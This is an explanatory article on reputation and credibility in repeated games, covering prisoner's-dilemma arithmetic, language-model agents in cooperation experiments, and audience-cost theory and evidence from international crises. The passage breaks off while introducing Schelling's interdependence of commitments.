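# Reputation and credibility reasoning in language model agents across repeated interactions

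## What reputation and credibility are worth in a repeated game

An actor's reputation is how others expect it to behave, based on its past conduct. Its credibility is how likely others think it is to carry out a particular threat or promise. Economists study both in markets, where a seller who cheats one buyer may lose many future buyers. Political scientists study them in crises between states, and disagree about whether backing down once makes a government's later threats less believable, and about how much support leaders lose at home for bluffing in public.

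Researchers have recently had language models bargain, trade and play simple games with one another, often in settings where each player can see what the others did before. They disagree about how being observed affects a model's choices. Some think models give far too much weight to how they look, some think models ignore it, and others think the answer varies from model to model. It's hard to judge between these views without a figure for what a good reputation is worth. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard simple game for studying trust and betrayal, provides one.

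### How a model agent comes to have an audience

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it becomes a *model agent* when someone uses its output to make a choice. In a typical experiment, a program writes a prompt containing the rules of a game, the payoffs and the history of play. The model replies, and the program extracts the move from the reply, calculates the points and writes the next prompt. The model keeps no memory of the game between prompts, so in round 4 it can take into account that its partner cheated in round 3 only if the program has copied round 3 into the prompt.

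Agents also learn from the prompt that they have an audience. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several arrangements for getting six language models to cooperate. In one, agents meet changing partners, and each agent's prompt states that later partners will see its move and may take it into account. The prompt also gives an 80% chance of another round after each one and lists who did what to whom. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of cooperation tests for five smaller models, varied whether agents were told they had an audience. Half of its prompts on this point told the agent that its choice would be recorded, that future opponents would see it, and that its public score would rise by one if it cooperated and fall by one if it defected. The other half told the agent that its choice was anonymous and would not be recorded. An agent's *public–private gap*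 is the difference in its behaviour between two such conditions.

When people write that a model agent "believes" others are watching, they mean only that its prompt contains a statement to that effect and its choices depend on that statement. The statement doesn't have to be true. Jung and colleagues wrote their trials in advance, each as a single round against a stranger, so no future opponent ever saw the score. Tewolde and colleagues did show later players the earlier moves, but they always ran fifteen rounds instead of using the 80% chance of another round to decide when play ended. They then weighted each round in the average by the probability that play would have reached it. An agent in either experiment has no way to find out whether what it was told is true.

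This makes audiences very easy to switch on and off, which is an advantage over experiments with people. It also leaves some doubt about what the agent has been told. The public prompt in Jung and colleagues' trials describes the game as a single round and then mentions future opponents. If the agent takes "a single round" literally, it has no later points to lose, so a good reputation is worth nothing. An agent that cooperates more in the public condition has either inferred that more games will follow or responded to something other than future points.

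### The prisoner's dilemma

The game dates from early 1950, when Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists. In the game itself, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The table below shows the agent's own points, and the same table applies to its partner.

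| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Agent defects | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who each maximize their own points therefore both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S (here 5, 3, 1 and 0) have this structure. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that researchers often also require 2R > T + S, which holds here because 6 > 5, so that the players can't do better by taking turns to exploit each other. Jung and colleagues use these same payoffs, while Tewolde and colleagues use 3, 2, 1 and 0.

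In a single round, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate, whatever the partner has done before. Tewolde and colleagues list *cheap talk*, meaning promises that nothing enforces, among the arrangements that fail to resolve the dilemma, because defection remains the better move no matter what the players promise.

### Playing again

Repeating the game changes the players' incentives, provided they don't know which round is the last. If they know there will be exactly thirty rounds, both defect in round 30 because there is no future to protect. Nothing done in round 29 can then affect round 30, so both defect in round 29 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters avoid this by ending the game at random. After each round there is a fixed chance, the *continuation probability* δ, that another follows. Dal Bó and Fréchette trace the method to an experiment that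 Roth and Murnighan published in 1978. At δ = 0.8, players can expect four more rounds on average, however many they have already played.

Prompts for model agents differ in the information they give about future rounds. Tewolde and colleagues state that δ = 0.8. In their tests of repeated play with one partner, Jung and colleagues tell the agent the exact number of rounds, which in strict theory removes the reason to cooperate with another selfish reasoner. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, do not give the number of rounds, so the agent has to guess δ.

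In a repeated game, cooperation can benefit a player through direct or indirect reciprocity, which Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) define in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*. Under *direct reciprocity*, my behaviour towards you depends on what you have done to me. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Under *indirect reciprocity*, my behaviour towards you also depends on what you have done to others. I might help you today even if we never meet again, because someone else may see it and help me tomorrow.

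Vallinder and Hughes designed an experiment to isolate indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents play twelve rounds of a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and the other receives double the amount. No two agents are paired more than once, so an agent can't directly reward or punish a partner for how it was treated. Instead, the donor's prompt describes how the recipient behaved earlier, and the donor uses this to decide how much to give.

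Indirect reciprocity is more complicated than direct reciprocity because it needs a way to turn people's actions into reputations. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides the social norm this requires into an action rule, which prescribes how to treat people given their reputations, and an assessment rule, which determines how reputations change after people act. The simplest assessment rule is *image scoring*, where cooperating raises your score and defecting lowers it. Schmid and colleagues explain that this penalises anyone who punishes a cheat, because refusing to help a known defector still counts as a defection and lowers your score. More stable rules take into account whom an act was directed at and excuse defection against someone with a bad reputation. These rules need a longer record, because to know whether your defection last week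 was justified, I have to know what your partner had done the week before.

### Guarding a name, reading names and keeping one's word

Discussions of model agents often use "reputation" for several abilities that can come apart.

Jung and colleagues separately measure whether an agent guards its own reputation and whether it treats partners according to their records. They measure the first by subtracting the agent's cooperation rate in private from its rate in public, and the second by subtracting its cooperation rate with low-scoring strangers from its rate with high-scoring ones. An agent could do very well on the second measure by cooperating only with high-scoring strangers, yet cooperate at the same rate in public and in private.

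Protecting one's own reputation can conflict with responding to a partner's. Under the scoring rule in the agents' prompts, an agent loses a point for defecting, whoever its partner is. An agent protecting its score should therefore cooperate in public even with a stranger who has defected five times in a row, while an agent treating others as they deserve should defect. If a model cooperates with a known defector in front of an audience, it may have failed to use the defector's record, or it may have been protecting its own record.

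Keeping one's word is also different, because the agent must first announce a threat or a promise. It concerns the *signal–action gap*, the difference between the announcement and the act that follows. An agent that has always cooperated may never have promised anything, and one that announces every betrayal keeps its word perfectly. Keeping promises is still valuable for the same reason as good conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma, breaking a promise does not in itself lower the agent's payoff, and it lowers later payoffs only if others notice the breach and treat the agent worse because of it. The arithmetic below therefore applies to credibility too, with the broken promise or threat as the act that others see.

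### The price of one defection

If an agent that has been cooperating with cooperative partners defects once, it earns T instead of R in that round, a gain of T − R.

Against this stands what others may do about it. Let q be the probability that later partners learn of the defection and act on it. Assume that if they do, they defect against the agent from then on, and that the agent, seeing this, defects too. It then earns P in every later round where it would have earned R. The next round happens with probability δ, the one after with probability δ², and so on, so the expected loss is

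q × (R − P) × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

This is the value of the agent's reputation, or at least of the part that one defection puts at risk. The agent does better by cooperating when that value exceeds T − R.

With the payoffs above, the gain from defecting is 5 − 3 = 2. At δ = 0.8, when an agent expects four more rounds, the expected loss is q × 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 8q. Cooperating is therefore better if q exceeds 0.25, meaning that more than one defection in four comes to light and draws a response from the partner. If every defection does (q = 1), the gain and loss are equal at δ = 0.5, and cooperating is better at any higher δ.

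| δ | Expected further rounds | Loss if partners are certain to respond | q needed for cooperation to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 | 0.11 |

The threshold is the same whether an agent defects once, as the calculation assumes, or keeps defecting until caught. At δ = 0.8 and q = 0.25, an agent that defects in every round until its partners stop cooperating with it can expect 15 points in total, the same as an agent that always cooperates.

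The quantity q combines two separate events: others have to find out what a player did, and they have to care. Schmid and colleagues give the second event its own parameter, the probability that a player takes a co-player's dealings with third parties into account. When it is zero, everyone relies on personal experience, and a cheat can keep moving on to new victims indefinitely. Agents in *CoopEval* read in their prompts that later players will see their move, but only that it "may" influence those players, so an agent, which knows δ, still has to guess q.

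The information that reaches others can also be wrong. Schmid and colleagues analyze a version of the game where cooperating lowers the player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. For direct reciprocity, the formula above then reduces to their condition that δ, the chance that the same two players meet again, must be at least c/b. Indirect reciprocity can work at lower values of δ because many more people can respond, but only if observers misread what they see with a probability below (1 − c/b)/2. If b is three times c, the limit is one in three. Above that limit, gossip is too unreliable to be useful, and players do better relying on their own experience.

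The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that partners punish forever, which most real systems violate. In their main experiments, Tewolde and colleagues show each agent only the last three rounds. If punishment lasts only as long as that record, the infinite sum shrinks to δ + δ² + δ³, which at δ = 0.8 is 1.95 instead of 4, and the required q roughly doubles to 0.51. (Their payoffs give the same thresholds as those used here, because in both games the gain from defecting equals the per-round loss when cooperation ends.) Since all later players in that experiment see a defection, cooperating is still the better choice if slightly more than half of them can be expected to respond to it.

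Online markets show other ways the loss can shrink. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes how ratings on a site like eBay let future buyers punish a seller who cheated someone else, and how people get around those ratings. A user with a bad reputation can return under a new name, so punishment can't leave anyone worse off than a newcomer, and a newcomer's earnings replace P in the formula. If the market treats newcomers as well as everyone else, the loss is zero and a good reputation is worth nothing. Communities can respond by giving newcomers poor terms until they build up a record. Ratings may also be missing or dishonest, which lowers q. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad, so a cheated buyer had reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay moved to a system that rates only sellers,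 which stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings.

Name changes are a bigger problem with model agents than with eBay sellers, because an agent's identity in these experiments is a label such as "Agent #10", and whoever runs the agent can change that label by editing one line of text.

### Overweighting and neglect

Under this formula, an agent *overweights* reputation when it gives up more to keep a good name than it can expect to gain from it later, and *neglects* reputation when it gives up less. A *calibrated* agent responds to an audience in proportion to how much the audience's opinion will affect later outcomes.

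With δ still at 0.8, suppose the prompt makes clear that there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will learn of a defection and act on it. The agent's reputation is then worth 0.8 points, and protecting it means giving up 2, so an agent that cooperates only to protect its reputation loses 1.2 points overall. If the chance is nine in ten, the reputation is worth 7.2 points, and an agent that defects to gain 2 ends up 5.2 points worse off. When the future is long, an agent usually loses more by neglecting its reputation than by protecting it unnecessarily.

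An agent overweights reputation only when it gives up too much for the sake of the audience. Some agents cooperate in private too, at the expense of their own payoff, perhaps because training has made them agreeable. They may be giving up too much, but not for reputation, since an audience doesn't change what they do. Overweighting shows up in the gap between public and private behavior, when telling an agent that others are watching changes its choices more than the stakes justify. An agent that behaves the same in both settings, at stakes where a gap would benefit it, may be neglecting reputation.

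Jung and colleagues print a reasoning trace in which Qwen3, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, neglects future rounds in a thirty-round game with one partner. Qwen3 lets p be the chance that the opponent cooperates, calculates that cooperating yields 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and concludes that it should defect because the second number is always larger. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it has no term for the future, so no value of δ could have changed the conclusion. It also ignores that p depends on what the agent does. The most generous of the programmed opponents in that experiment always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, but only 18% of the time after an agent had exploited it. Against that opponent, an agent that always defects averages about 2.3 points a round, while one that always cooperates gets 3.

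### When everyone expects the worst

Defection alone doesn't show that an agent neglects its reputation. The formula assumes that partners cooperate with agents in good standing. If all the others defect regardless of what anyone does, the agent cannot earn R and loses nothing from a bad reputation, so it should defect in every round, before any audience, at any δ.

Universal defection is an *equilibrium* of the repeated game, meaning that no player can gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. Schmid and colleagues find that it remains one at all parameter values. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can also be an equilibrium with a high enough δ and a full enough record, but note that their theorem doesn't exclude universal defection. Their proof relies on *grim trigger*, a strategy in which a player cooperates as long as everyone has cooperated and defects permanently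 after any defection. Grim trigger supports cooperation if all players use it, but this gives no reason to expect that they will.

An agent that defects in full view of others may have ignored its reputation, or it may have concluded that these partners won't reward a good one. Its behavior alone doesn't show which, but we can calculate how pessimistic the second agent would have to be. Suppose it faces a fixed partner who sees every move and who either plays grim trigger or always defects. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns more than constant defection if the chance that the partner plays grim trigger is above one in seven. At δ = 0.6 the chance has to be above one half, and at δ = 0.5 the agent has to be certain. Pessimism is therefore a plausible explanation for defection when δ is low. When δ is high and the partner sees every move, the agent would have to think a grim-trigger partner very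 unlikely, and an experimenter can ask whether it does.

Uncertainty about the other player also seems to matter a good deal when people decide whether to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from fifteen papers on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Subjects cooperated more where theory allows cooperation as an equilibrium, but this alone wasn't enough to make most of them cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was a good bet even under serious doubt about what the other player would do.

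People also seem to learn what future rounds are worth by playing several repeated games. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to estimate how often people cooperate in the opening round of a game whose payoffs favor cooperation somewhat more than those above. In the first repeated game people play, raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases cooperation only from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%.

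Model agents mostly don't get that chance, since nothing carries over from one game to the next unless the experimenter's program writes it into the prompt. They have presumably read about the prisoner's dilemma many times in training, but reading about it is different from losing points in it. The human first-game figures are probably the fairer comparison for a model playing from a fresh prompt, and those first-time players were already responding too weakly to the future by the formula's standard.

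## Audience costs and why public threats may be believed

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, later partners punish a cheat by defecting. Voters may similarly turn against a leader who publicly threatens another country with war and then does nothing. Political scientists call this loss of support an *audience cost*, and many of them think it helps explain why governments sometimes believe one another's threats.

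Threats are hard to believe because leaders who would fight and leaders who wouldn't both want the other side to think they would. Both can make the same threat, so the other side learns very little from the threat alone. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) uses a simple game to explain how voters change this. Leader A threatens war to get something that leader B holds. B either concedes or resists. If B resists, A has to fight or back down.

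Suppose war is worth −3 to A, counting both the chance of winning and what A would win, and backing down is worth 0. A's threat is then a bluff, and if B knows these numbers, B resists. Now suppose A's voters punish broken threats. If the punishment subtracts 2, backing down gives A −2, which is still better than −3, so the threat remains a bluff. If it subtracts 4, backing down gives A −4, so A would rather fight and the threat is no longer a bluff. The same is true of any audience cost above 3.

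B doesn't have to be certain that A will fight. Suppose the disputed thing is worth 4 to B, war is worth −2 and conceding is worth 0. If B thinks A will fight with probability p, resisting is worth 4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p on average, so B should concede once p is above two thirds.

When B concedes, A wins the prize without a war or an audience cost. A therefore loses nothing by making a public threat that works, which is a large part of the theory's appeal. The danger is that A is now ready to fight a war it would have preferred to avoid, and will have to fight it if B misjudges the situation.

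### Fearon's model

In this example, B knows A's audience cost, and the cost is fixed. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994), the cost grows during the crisis, and each leader is unsure how bad a war would be for the other. *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) restates the game with explicit payoffs that can be used to work through an example.

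Two leaders want the same prize, worth v to each. At every moment, each can attack, back down or escalate, which here means holding out in public a little longer. If either attacks, each gets a war payoff of −w, where w differs from leader to leader. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost of ct, where t is how long the crisis has lasted and c is how fast the cost grows. Leaders know their own w but only the range of values the other's might take. War is worse for both than never having had the dispute, so without an audience neither would carry out a threat.

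Consider a leader who will give in eventually and is deciding whether to hold out for one more day. Holding out adds c to the audience cost. But there is some chance, λ, that the opponent gives in that day, and then the leader wins v and escapes the cost ct that has built up so far. Holding out and quitting are equally good when λ(v + ct) = c, or

λ = c/(v + ct).

In equilibrium, each side backs down at exactly the rate that keeps the other side undecided. This lasts until a time t\*, when the audience cost is so high that everyone still in the crisis would rather fight than back down. Only leaders whose w is above ct\* back down, and they all do so before t\*.

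Suppose two leaders dispute a prize worth 10, and each leader's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. The leaders are identical except that one runs a democracy, where the audience cost grows by 2 a week, and the other runs an autocracy, where it grows by 1. Solving Özyurt's equations with Fearon's kind of uncertainty gives a crisis of at most ten weeks.

| Week | Democratic leader has backed down by now | If not, chance of never backing down | Autocrat has backed down by now | If not, chance of never backing down |
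|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 60% | 46% | 47% |
| 5 | 33% | 75% | 63% | 67% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The percentages apply only if the other side hasn't ended the crisis first. The third and fifth columns show what an opponent learns. An opponent learns little from a leader's opening statement, because leaders who will quit in week 3 make the same statement. They learn much more if the leader holds out for five weeks, because many of the leaders who were going to quit have done so by then.

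In this example, the democratic leader gets the prize in 64% of crises and the autocrat in 23%, while the remaining 13% end in war. The democratic leader's advantage comes entirely from the audience. Half of the possible democratic leaders end up preferring war to a humiliating retreat, compared with a quarter of the autocrats. Some autocrats foresee this and concede on the first day.

In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. If both sides could observe military strength and the stakes beforehand, these have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because leaders already considered them when deciding whether to start it. Fearon also concluded that democracies should be able to communicate their intentions more clearly, which might make them less afraid of one another.

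Özyurt shows that one of these conclusions depends on why leaders refuse to quit. In Fearon's version, a faster-growing audience cost makes more leaders unwilling to quit. Özyurt instead gives both sides the same fixed probability z of having a leader who would never quit, for instance because they firmly believe the country wouldn't accept it. A fast-growing cost then helps only if v/w is greater than z/(1 − z), where w is now the same known cost of war for both sides. If the prize is worth half of what a war would cost, z has to be below one third. Above that, the leader with the slower-growing cost has the advantage, because that leader's persistence is more informative. Even in the table, holding out for five weeks raises the autocrat's figure from 33% to 67%, but the democratic leader's only from 50% to 75%.

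In Özyurt's model, an audience cost that a leader takes on all at once at the start always helps, and only a cost that grows quickly can hurt. Özyurt suggests this may be why democratic leaders make firm public threats in some crises and avoid them in others. For example, Britain seriously warned Argentina over the Falklands in 1982 but made only mild threats against Iran during the Abadan crisis of 1951.

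### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways leaders can show that they are serious. Leaders *tie their hands* when they do something that will hurt them later if they don't follow through, such as making a public threat. They *sink costs* when they spend money up front that they can't recover whatever happens, for example by mobilizing troops.

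Spending on mobilization doesn't change whether a leader prefers war to backing down. For leader A, war is worth −3 and backing down 0. If A spends 2 on mobilization, war is worth −5 and backing down −2, so A will still back down if B resists. The spending can only show what kind of leader A is, and only if it is so large that a bluffer wouldn't spend it even for a good chance at the prize. A leader who really would fight then has to give up much of the prize's value to prove it. By contrast, a leader who ties hands loses nothing if the other side gives in. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

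Leaders never bluff in either of Fearon's games, meaning that nobody takes on the cost and then gives way when challenged. Real leaders sometimes do, which Fearon treated as a puzzle. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization works in both ways at once, since troops cost money and also make winning more likely. If troops cost A 2 but raise the value of war to A by 4, war is worth −1 and backing down −2, so A will now fight. In Slantchev's model, unlike Fearon's, bluffing can happen in equilibrium.

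### Do citizens punish a broken threat?

This argument assumes that voters punish leaders for bluffing, which is hard to check from history because if the punishment is severe, leaders will avoid bluffing and few will ever be punished. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) note in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

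Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, got around the problem by asking people about invented crises. In one online experiment, a representative sample of 1,127 American adults read that a country had sent its military to take over a neighbor. The attacker's strength, motives and form of government varied at random, as did whether the invasion would affect America's safety and economy. The attacker always won, but half the respondents read that the president stayed out, while the other half read that the president threatened to use force and didn't follow through.

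Among those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president handled the situation, compared with 33% of those who read that he stayed out. The difference is 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22). Its direction wasn't obvious beforehand, because some scholars had expected voters to care only about how a crisis turned out, and others had expected them to give a leader credit for trying.

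Tomz found audience costs across the population, especially among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. He also found preliminary evidence that these costs arise because citizens care about the international reputation of their country or leader. Scholars disagree about whether foreign governments judge a country by its past retreats, but voters who believe they do can punish a leader for backing down even if that belief is wrong.

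Leaders also have to expect the punishment, or it can't affect what they do. In 2006, Tomz and three students gave nearly the same story to 47 members of the British House of Commons and asked how most voters would react. Of those who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the difference is 19 to 66 points, but even the low end is larger than the difference Tomz found among American voters.

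These experiments show that an audience cost exists, though half the people who read about the empty threat didn't disapprove. They don't show that the cost is large enough to make A's threat credible. For that, it would have to exceed what A would lose by fighting, and nobody knows how to compare 16 points of disapproval with that loss.

Audience costs also may not grow in the way Fearon assumed. Tomz reports that they increase with the level of escalation. But according to Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, the increase appears when a country backs down after fighting has begun, and Tomz's data don't show that displays of force before a war raise the cost further. If so, the evidence doesn't fit very well with Fearon's view that leaders gradually raise the stakes. A threat that creates its full audience cost at once can still discourage a leader from backing down.

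The basic finding has held up outside the United States. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) ran the same audience cost experiment in seven democracies in early 2023, with about 2,000 people per country in the main comparison. In all seven, leaders who made an empty threat got lower approval than leaders who stayed out without making a threat. The average effect was 0.66 points on a seven-point scale, about half the effect in the American experiment they were replicating (Kertzer and Brutger, 2016).

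### Inconsistency or bad policy?

Unlike a president who stays out, a president who makes an empty threat has both made a threat and failed to keep it. A dove might disapprove of the threat of force itself. In *Promises or Policies*, Chaudoin (2012) raises this problem with the earlier experiments and argues that people's views on policy matter more than their wish for consistency.

Chaudoin tested audience costs with a survey about trade. Respondents read arguments for and against new trade barriers and learned what their leader had decided. For some, the argument against was that the barriers would break an international agreement. Approval fell significantly in the sample as a whole, but the drop came from people with no opinion on trade. Those who supported or opposed free trade reacted much less. In a follow-up survey, the prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the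 law both affected opinion more than inconsistency did.

Trade may be a hard case for audience costs, since many people's jobs depend on it. Fewer people probably have a settled view on whether to defend an unnamed country from its neighbor. Still, leaders threaten war over issues their voters may already feel strongly about. Chaudoin's results suggest that such threats would create smaller audience costs than the surveys about invented crises imply.

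Kertzer and Brutger dealt with the problem by adding a leader who makes a threat and carries it out. This splits the audience cost into a *belligerence cost*, the difference in approval between that leader and one who stays out, and an *inconsistency cost*, the difference in approval between backing down and following through. The two add up to the total, apart from rounding. The supplement to *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* gives both for each country, with negative numbers meaning lower approval.

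| Sample | Total effect of an empty threat | Belligerence part | Inconsistency part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| United States | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| All seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |
| Original US experiment | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

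People in every country marked leaders down for the inconsistency of breaking a threat, by about as much on average as in the original experiment. The total effect halved because Americans, who disliked a leader who used force in the original experiment, liked one in 2023. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suspect that the war in Ukraine had made getting involved more popular.

The inconsistency column doesn't isolate inconsistency perfectly, though, because a leader who backs down has both broken a threat and chosen not to fight. Hawks should dislike the choice not to fight even if no threat had been broken, and they do react more strongly. The supplement's estimates imply an inconsistency cost of about 1.35 points among the most hawkish respondents on a five-point hawkishness scale, and 0.4 among the most dovish. Doves have a policy reason to be glad that the leader backed down, so the cost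 among them suggests that some people do punish the broken threat itself, although by much less than the headline numbers.

### What happened in real crises

Historians and political scientists who have studied actual crises are mostly more skeptical of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for cases where audience costs made a difference and found hardly any. They give four reasons for this.

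One objection to audience cost theory is that leaders rarely make the kind of threat it needs. They prefer to keep their options open, so they warn of unspecified "grave consequences" and can later claim that the threat didn't apply. An older study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threat that committed a leader who wasn't already committed. A defender of the theory can reply that leaders should behave this way if audience costs are real and dangerous. That may be right, but it also means that leaders seldom use the mechanism to win crises, though Fearon had described it as crucial.

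Snyder and Borghard's next reason is that voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said. Their main example is the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to pull its forces back from the canal and let British and French troops in. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields, landed a small force and then withdrew under heavy financial pressure from the United States. If voters punish broken ultimatums, they should have punished Anthony Eden, the British prime minister. But 53% of Britons polled just after the ceasefire agreed with his handling of the crisis. Eden resigned the following January because of ill health, and the Conservative party increased its majority at the next election.

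But the British public had never much liked the ultimatum. When pollsters asked about one in September, 49% disapproved and 34% approved. People who didn't want a war had good reason to be relieved when it stopped. The case shows that voters' views on policy can outweigh an audience cost, but it can't show that the cost was zero, because nobody knows how popular Eden would have been without the ultimatum. In a survey experiment, Tomz can ask a second group about a leader who made no threat.

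Their third reason is that voters care about national honor whether or not the leader has made a threat. British newspapers were worrying about the country's prestige weeks before Eden's ultimatum. During the Iran hostage crisis, in late 1979, most Americans opposed a military response to the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran. By mid-March 1980, 60% wanted stronger action, but President Carter did not threaten to use force until April. He did little to carry out the threat after a failed rescue attempt, and he lost the election that year. Snyder and Borghard argue that voters punished him for a weak policy they had already turned against. Because public opinion shifted before the threat, it would be hard to attribute the punishment to the threat.

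The last reason is that an audience cost can add credibility to a threat only if the government receiving it believes the sender's voters would punish a retreat. At Suez, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, followed British opinion but drew the opposite conclusion. Footage of a huge antiwar rally in London led him to drop plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Eden's accountability to the public made the ultimatum less believable. This is consistent with the theory, since backing down carries no audience cost if voters would welcome it, but it means that being a democracy doesn't by itself make threats credible.

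Tomz's interviews cast doubt on that link too. When he asked the British politicians whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose the democratic leader, 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Some pointed out that dictators can't share the blame, depend on looking strong and often don't survive losing office. Snyder and Borghard, citing the political scientist Jessica Weeks, likewise allow that autocrats may be able to commit themselves to a threat if they answer to a domestic elite. Fearon's reasoning applies to such an elite as well as it does to voters if its members have a reason and the means to act together against their leader, and foreigners can see that they do.

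Snyder and Borghard found little evidence of audience costs. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found no sign of them either. The usual reply is that large audience costs would deter the bluffs that would reveal them, which is called the dark matter problem. Snyder and Borghard answer that some leaders do bluff and get caught, so researchers can see what happens next. They also chose the cases that looked most favorable to the theory. This is a reasonable answer, but the leaders who bluff are probably the ones who expected to get away with it, so what happened to them may understate the cost that deterred the others.

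Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco try to measure audience costs with a statistical model. They treat international disputes as an infinitely repeated game in which countries anticipate both future conflicts and the cost of backing down. They then estimate the audience cost for each country that best fits how disputes actually began and ended. The method doesn't assume that democracies have higher costs. Unlike simpler comparisons, it also accounts for the possibility that a country may accept a large audience cost today if it expects a long peace afterwards. But the estimates are reliable only if the game accurately describes how governments reason, and Snyder and Borghard's case studies give reasons to doubt that it does.

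The surveys and the case studies conflict less than they seem to. In a survey, everyone knows about the broken threat because the researcher has just described it. In a real crisis, voters hear about many other things, and the leader can offer excuses. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz in which audience costs were much smaller when the president could point to new information that justified backing down. Most plausibly, people do dislike broken threats, but usually not enough to decide a crisis when voters have strong views about the policy or the leader has a good excuse.

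### Predictions for anyone who speaks before acting

Fearon's argument applies whenever a speaker announces an act and listeners can penalize the speaker for going back on it, even if there is no electorate. The speaker can be a company, a union or a language model, so the argument gives some predictions for experiments in which model agents make public threats or promises.

A penalty for backing down should change a speaker's behavior only if it is larger than what the speaker would lose by carrying out the threat. If carrying out the threat would lose the speaker 3 points, raising the penalty from 1 to 2 should make no difference, while raising it from 2 to 4 should turn a bluff into a real threat. If an agent keeps its word more faithfully whenever it has an audience, even one that can't penalize it, something other than the penalty is affecting its behavior.

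The penalty should also affect what agents say. Agents that face a large penalty should make fewer threats they don't intend to carry out, and should word the remaining ones more vaguely. An experiment that measures only whether agents follow through on their announcements would miss this, because an agent can keep a perfect record by never announcing anything.

Listeners should believe a public threat more than a private one only if they think the speaker's audience would punish a retreat. If the audience opposes the threatened act, as much of the British public did in 1956, listeners should give little weight to the fact that the threat was public.

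Model agents have no voters, so any penalty for breaking a threat has to come from the partners they meet later, unless the experimenter sets one directly. Suppose these partners treat a broken threat like a defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the expected loss at δ = 0.8 was 8q, with q the chance that they find out and respond. If carrying out a threat would lower the agent's payoff by 3, the threat is then credible if q is above 0.375. If partners can see only the last three rounds, and so punish for only three, q has to be above 0.77. At δ = 0.5 the loss can't exceed 2 even if every partner responds, so making the threat in public shouldn't make it more believable.

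## The dispute over whether past behaviour makes threats credible

When a leader backs down, foreign governments notice as well as voters, and they may decide that the leader's next threat is also a bluff. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this mattered so much that a country should sometimes fight over places it cares little about. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he used the word "face" for other countries' expectations of how a country will behave, and considered it one of the few things worth fighting over.

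Schelling argued that a country's commitments are interdependent. If the United States gave way to one Soviet probe, Soviet leaders would expect it to give way to the next, wherever that came. The strongest form of the claim is that a country's conduct in a territorial dispute in Asia affects how a different opponent treats it in a dispute about something else in Europe.

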